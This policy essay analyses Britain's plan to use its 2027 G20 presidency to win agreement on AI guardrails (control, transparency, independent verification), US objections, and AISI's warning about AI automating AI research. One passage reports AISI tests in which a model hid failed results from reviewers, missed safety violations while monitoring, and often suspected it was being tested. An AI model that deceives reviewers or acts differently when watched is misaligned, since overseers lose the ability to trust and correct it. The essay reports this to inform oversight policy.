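### What the G20 can and cannot do

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States and China, where nearly all the leading AI developers are based. It has no founding treaty, permanent staff or court. Its leaders agree declarations by consensus, but these are political promises, unlike the binding convention that some British MPs want. A Manchester Compact could not by itself make OpenAI submit a model for testing, because each government would have to carry out its promises under its own laws.

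Declarations can still influence what governments do. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, pointed out that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, G20 members had already endorsed principles that AI should be safe, transparent and accountable, but they were too general to settle any of the later disputes about testing.

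The G20 achieved more in finance. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the group, used the 2009 London summit to win support for stricter financial regulation after the banking crisis. The leaders also created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks and agrees standards for national regulators to apply. Burnham hopes to follow Brown's model, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. The precedent is awkward for him because the board, one of the summit's most lasting results, was a new international body.

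The country holding the G20 presidency sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and leads the drafting. In 2026 this let the Trump administration decide how the G20 discussed AI. Britain will have the same powers until its leaders' summit, which the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. It can keep AI safety on the agenda all year, but it cannot outvote a member that objects.

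### The American position

A White House official set out the American position on 1 September, as a two-day G20 meeting on technology opened in North Carolina. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, hosted the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk took part by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. China's embassy did not say whether China would attend. The meeting was the first in a series leading up to the Miami summit, so other governments had about three months to negotiate over the American request.

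Stan called the American argument "procedural rather than substantive" and thought this made it effective. The administration had to oppose only the creation of institutions that might impose safety measures, not any particular measure. This still leaves Britain some room for an agreement, because a government that objects to new institutions can agree on how to test a model or what to report after an accident, provided each country enforces the agreement itself. National enforcement would also fit Kratsios's view that rules for AI should be local.

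The American objection has reasonable grounds. International bodies are often slow, and one that included China could give a rival government influence over American companies. But such bodies can collect evidence from many countries and warn all of them at once. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, for example, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The nearest equivalent to the Board for AI itself is the UN's scientific panel, which the United States voted against.

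Trump broadened the objection on 22 September, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. A week later he signed the White House Accord with leading developers, and in October his task force began demanding reports of security incidents. These steps moved his domestic policy towards some of the measures Britain wanted, but the administration does not appear to have softened its opposition to international oversight.

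### Burnham's speech and the Manchester Compact

Burnham introduced his plan in New York. On the eve of the General Assembly he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the European Union, the United States and China and the expertise of the AI Security Institute (AISI) (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency*). He said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would assure Trump that Britain favoured a measured approach.

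The two men first met on 22 September. Lawless (2026), in *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham*, reported that they talked past the scheduled 30 minutes and that Trump called Burnham "a natural business person". That evening, a few hours after Trump rejected global control of AI, Burnham told the General Assembly that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about the technology. He promised to use the G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to Stan (2026), in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*.

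He gave more detail on 30 November to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
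- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- **AI for good:** developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham presented these as a starting point for discussion and told the committee that Britain was not the only country with good ideas about AI. He credited Rishi Sunak with creating AISI, which he called a "global asset". He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

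His offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries could be one of the more useful parts of the plan, because few governments can test a frontier model themselves. AISI could train their staff, help them use its software, or examine a model that their hospitals and banks already rely on. It could not share a developer's confidential information without permission, though, and every request would take staff away from its own tests. The October budget provided £500 million for purposes including cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools and hospitals, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much AISI would receive.

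The timetable may be a bigger problem than the money. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit. Developers were releasing major models every few weeks, so if leaders agree nothing until they meet in Manchester, they will be regulating models several generations newer than those that prompted the plan.

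### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Burnham based much of his warning on a letter from AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), which they wrote on 29 November and he published the next day. They described two developments that would be more dangerous together than separately. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up the work, and people might become less able to monitor the systems doing it. On this basis, the directors gave a heavily hedged warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read that warning to MPs.

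The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains how the process works. AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce better AI. If this cycle runs without human involvement, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. AISI thinks the speed and extent of this automation are uncertain and that progress could slow down as well as accelerate.

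Burnham was less cautious than the directors whose letter he read from. He told MPs that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to AISI, but in the transcript that Byrne published, it comes after the quotation from the letter and is Burnham's own comment. The directors had written that it was highly uncertain how far automation would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI by itself.

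*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter also contained figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Neither figure measures how much faster research became. Anthropic's figure depends on what it means by "led", and OpenAI's could rise because agents were running many failed experiments. Still, the increase at Anthropic is so large that it would probably appear under a different definition too.

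The directors also said they knew of no method that would ensure a model always behaved as its developers intended, and no reliable evidence that present techniques could keep more capable systems safe. The techniques may still work, but on AISI's account no company can show that they will, and a company that plans to hand more of its research to AI should arguably be able to show this.

AISI's own tests gave some reason for concern. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One guess is that this reasoning, which should have made violations easier to find, instead made bad behaviour look justified. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently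 in ordinary use. If companies rely on AI to check the work of other AI, such failures could let mistakes through at every stage.

Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. By the first week of December, the closest thing it had published seems to have been the primer, which discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help governments follow the automation of research. The primer could form the basis of a standard, but other governments would have had at most two weeks to study any proposal that followed Burnham's statement. They are unlikely to approve anything technical in Miami, so a more realistic aim is an agreement to discuss the subject in 2027.

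### What the guardrails would require

To assess control, testers would have to measure how often a model acts against its instructions, how many of those cases the developer's monitoring catches and how quickly staff can stop the model. For AI that helps build AI, they would also need to know how much of the work people review and who decides to train the next model. A standard could require evidence of control and limit what a company may do without that evidence. It could not require a guarantee, since AISI has said that nobody knows how to give one.

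Setting those limits will be difficult. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A rule against any use of AI in research would ban what every leading developer already does, while one that applied only after people had left the process would come too late. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The wait is short, but an inspector could easily check it from the company's records.

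American policy is compatible with this guardrail but does not yet include it. The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended research on controlling AI systems, while Trump's June 2026 order covered only models with advanced hacking abilities. No federal rule requires developers to show that people can stop their models. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so British negotiators would probably do better to present control as a security issue.

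The transparency guardrail would require developers to disclose the results of safety tests, how they use AI internally and any serious incidents. A standard would need to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and specify who receives the report. The two governments are closest on this guardrail, because Trump's task force already demands incident reports, and California and New York set reporting deadlines by law. But American companies report to American officials, and Burnham wants "governments", in the plural, to know about the risks. The US could accept the guardrail and still decide for itself what to share with Britain or China.

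Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He probably meant the October review of Anthropic's risk report by METR, the American evaluator. Examples missing from the public version had led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a monitoring system would help people evade it. A good standard would let companies withhold such details from the public, but not from an official body able to judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

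Independent verification would require the experts to use unreleased models, including versions without their normal protections, and to compare a company's claims with its records. If they worked inside the laboratories, as Burnham suggested, they could also see how companies use models internally.

The US government accepts part of this. Six companies have promised under the Accord to hire outside auditors, though the companies pay them. CAISI, the American institute, tests models when developers agree, but ABC News reported that it no longer publishes its research. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, from different parties, wanted the administration to make safety standards and independent testing compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based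 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

The hardest question is whether an expert from another country would count. American officials who wanted AISI to wait its turn in September are unlikely to welcome a permanent foreign inspector at OpenAI, and would refuse a Chinese one. Members could instead agree on common methods and let each country appoint its own inspectors. Britain would then have to trust American inspectors, and China would have to trust both countries' inspectors. This would be weaker than shared inspections, but it would not require a new body.

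**AI for good** is the vaguest of the four. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models in the hands of "good actors". In practice, developers would have to vet customers for the most dangerous models, watch for misuse and disclose how well their safeguards worked. It would be harder to test companies on the benefits their models bring to science and medicine.

The Trump administration already applies a version of this guardrail. In the summer of 2026 it influenced which customers could use new American models and gave selected American organisations access first. Its June ban also excluded every British user, which shows that allies can disagree about who is a good actor. A strict reading of the guardrail would also cause problems for both China and the United States, because the leading models with public weights are Chinese and the AI Action Plan encouraged American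 companies to publish open models.

### Security cooperation during the dispute

The two governments disagreed about global rules but continued to work together on security. In his UN speech, Burnham announced that Britain was developing "a new AI defence partnership" with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but he gave no further detail. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. The partnership could operate entirely between other agencies, but it would be less useful if British experts could not examine the models most likely to help attackers.

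The need for such cooperation became more obvious in November, when a cyberattack took services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. According to the transcript published by Byrne, he also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Such a sudden rise can hardly be due only to organisations becoming more likely to notice or suspect AI.

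American officials then told the British agency about a more fundamental problem. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then announced the findings jointly in early December without disclosing the algorithms or their methods. After an American briefing, the National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It saw no immediate threat. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

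British experts presumably needed more than a bare warning to confirm the finding, so the briefing is good evidence that the two countries' security agencies still trust each other. It also shows how much Britain depends on that trust, because the British government apparently learned through the US government of a discovery about encryption that protects British banks and hospitals. The transparency guardrail could fix this if it required developers to warn every affected government, but warning each additional government would increase the risk of a leak before engineers had replaced the weak algorithms.

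### Could Britain broker an agreement with China?

Britain has some qualifications for the job. It persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and it has a testing institute that other governments respect. It owns none of the leading American or Chinese developers, so it has less commercial interest than either country in what the rules say. Trump seems to like Burnham. The developers may also help. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his November statement, and said some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

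The two powers also share some interests. Neither wants criminals to use AI against its banks, and neither gains if a company loses control of a model. They could agree to warn each other about serious accidents without revealing how their best models work.

Britain is not neutral, however. It belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, uses American models in its cyber defences and needs American goodwill for AISI's access. China could reasonably doubt that Britain would press the United States hard. The United States might see little reason to let an ally negotiate with China on its behalf when it can negotiate directly.

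The rivalry between the United States and China makes a G20 agreement harder to reach. Tanner and colleagues described a widening divide between the two countries over the summer of 2026. In November the United States and nine other members of the American-led Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily objected to the declaration in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Each power prefers to cooperate on its own terms, which leaves limited room for a British chair.

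Politico's analysis in early December, as summarised by Enikos, raised doubts about Britain as well as the two powers. Ministers disagreed with each other, and there was little time. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own minister in Cabinet. Colleagues who knew more about technology scorned his remark that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance. Other governments may wonder whether his interest will last once the negotiations become technical, though coming to the subject late does not make his proposals wrong.

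Conditions for an agreement are also less favourable than they were for Brown. By 2009 a financial crisis had damaged most G20 economies, the American government wanted joint action, and members had regulators who could apply what their leaders agreed. AI has caused accidents but no comparable crisis. Most members have no regulator for frontier models, and the United States opposes the kind of international body that Brown's summit created.

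### A smaller group of willing countries

If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could start with the countries that are ready. Burnham may already be considering a smaller group, since Enikos described the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that would unite rich countries around common standards. Canada is the most obvious partner because it has renewed its AI security agreement with Britain and has argued in the G20 for more attention to safety. The European Union already has binding AI rules. South Africa set a precedent for proceeding without the United States in November 2025, when it issued a leaders' declaration at the G20 summit despite an American boycott.

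Such a group could adopt common tests and share incident reports without waiting for other countries. It could also answer business secretary Jonathan Reynolds's main objection to a British law, that no country could act by itself. A developer might do without British customers for a few months, but it would be much less willing to lose customers in Britain, Canada and the European Union at once. The coalition would therefore have more influence over companies by making testing a condition of sale than by signing another statement of principles.

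The group would still lack authority over the places where companies build most frontier models. American officials could again ask developers to withhold their models, and Chinese developers could publish the weights of their models before anyone in the group had tested them. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs, which might lead some members to leave.

In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). American leadership would give the rules more influence over American developers and might suit an administration that dislikes global bodies but makes agreements with partners it chooses. Britain could contribute AISI's methods and staff, and in return ask for a written assurance that its testers would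 see new models before release. China would probably stay outside, and Burnham would have to give up the idea of brokering between the two powers.
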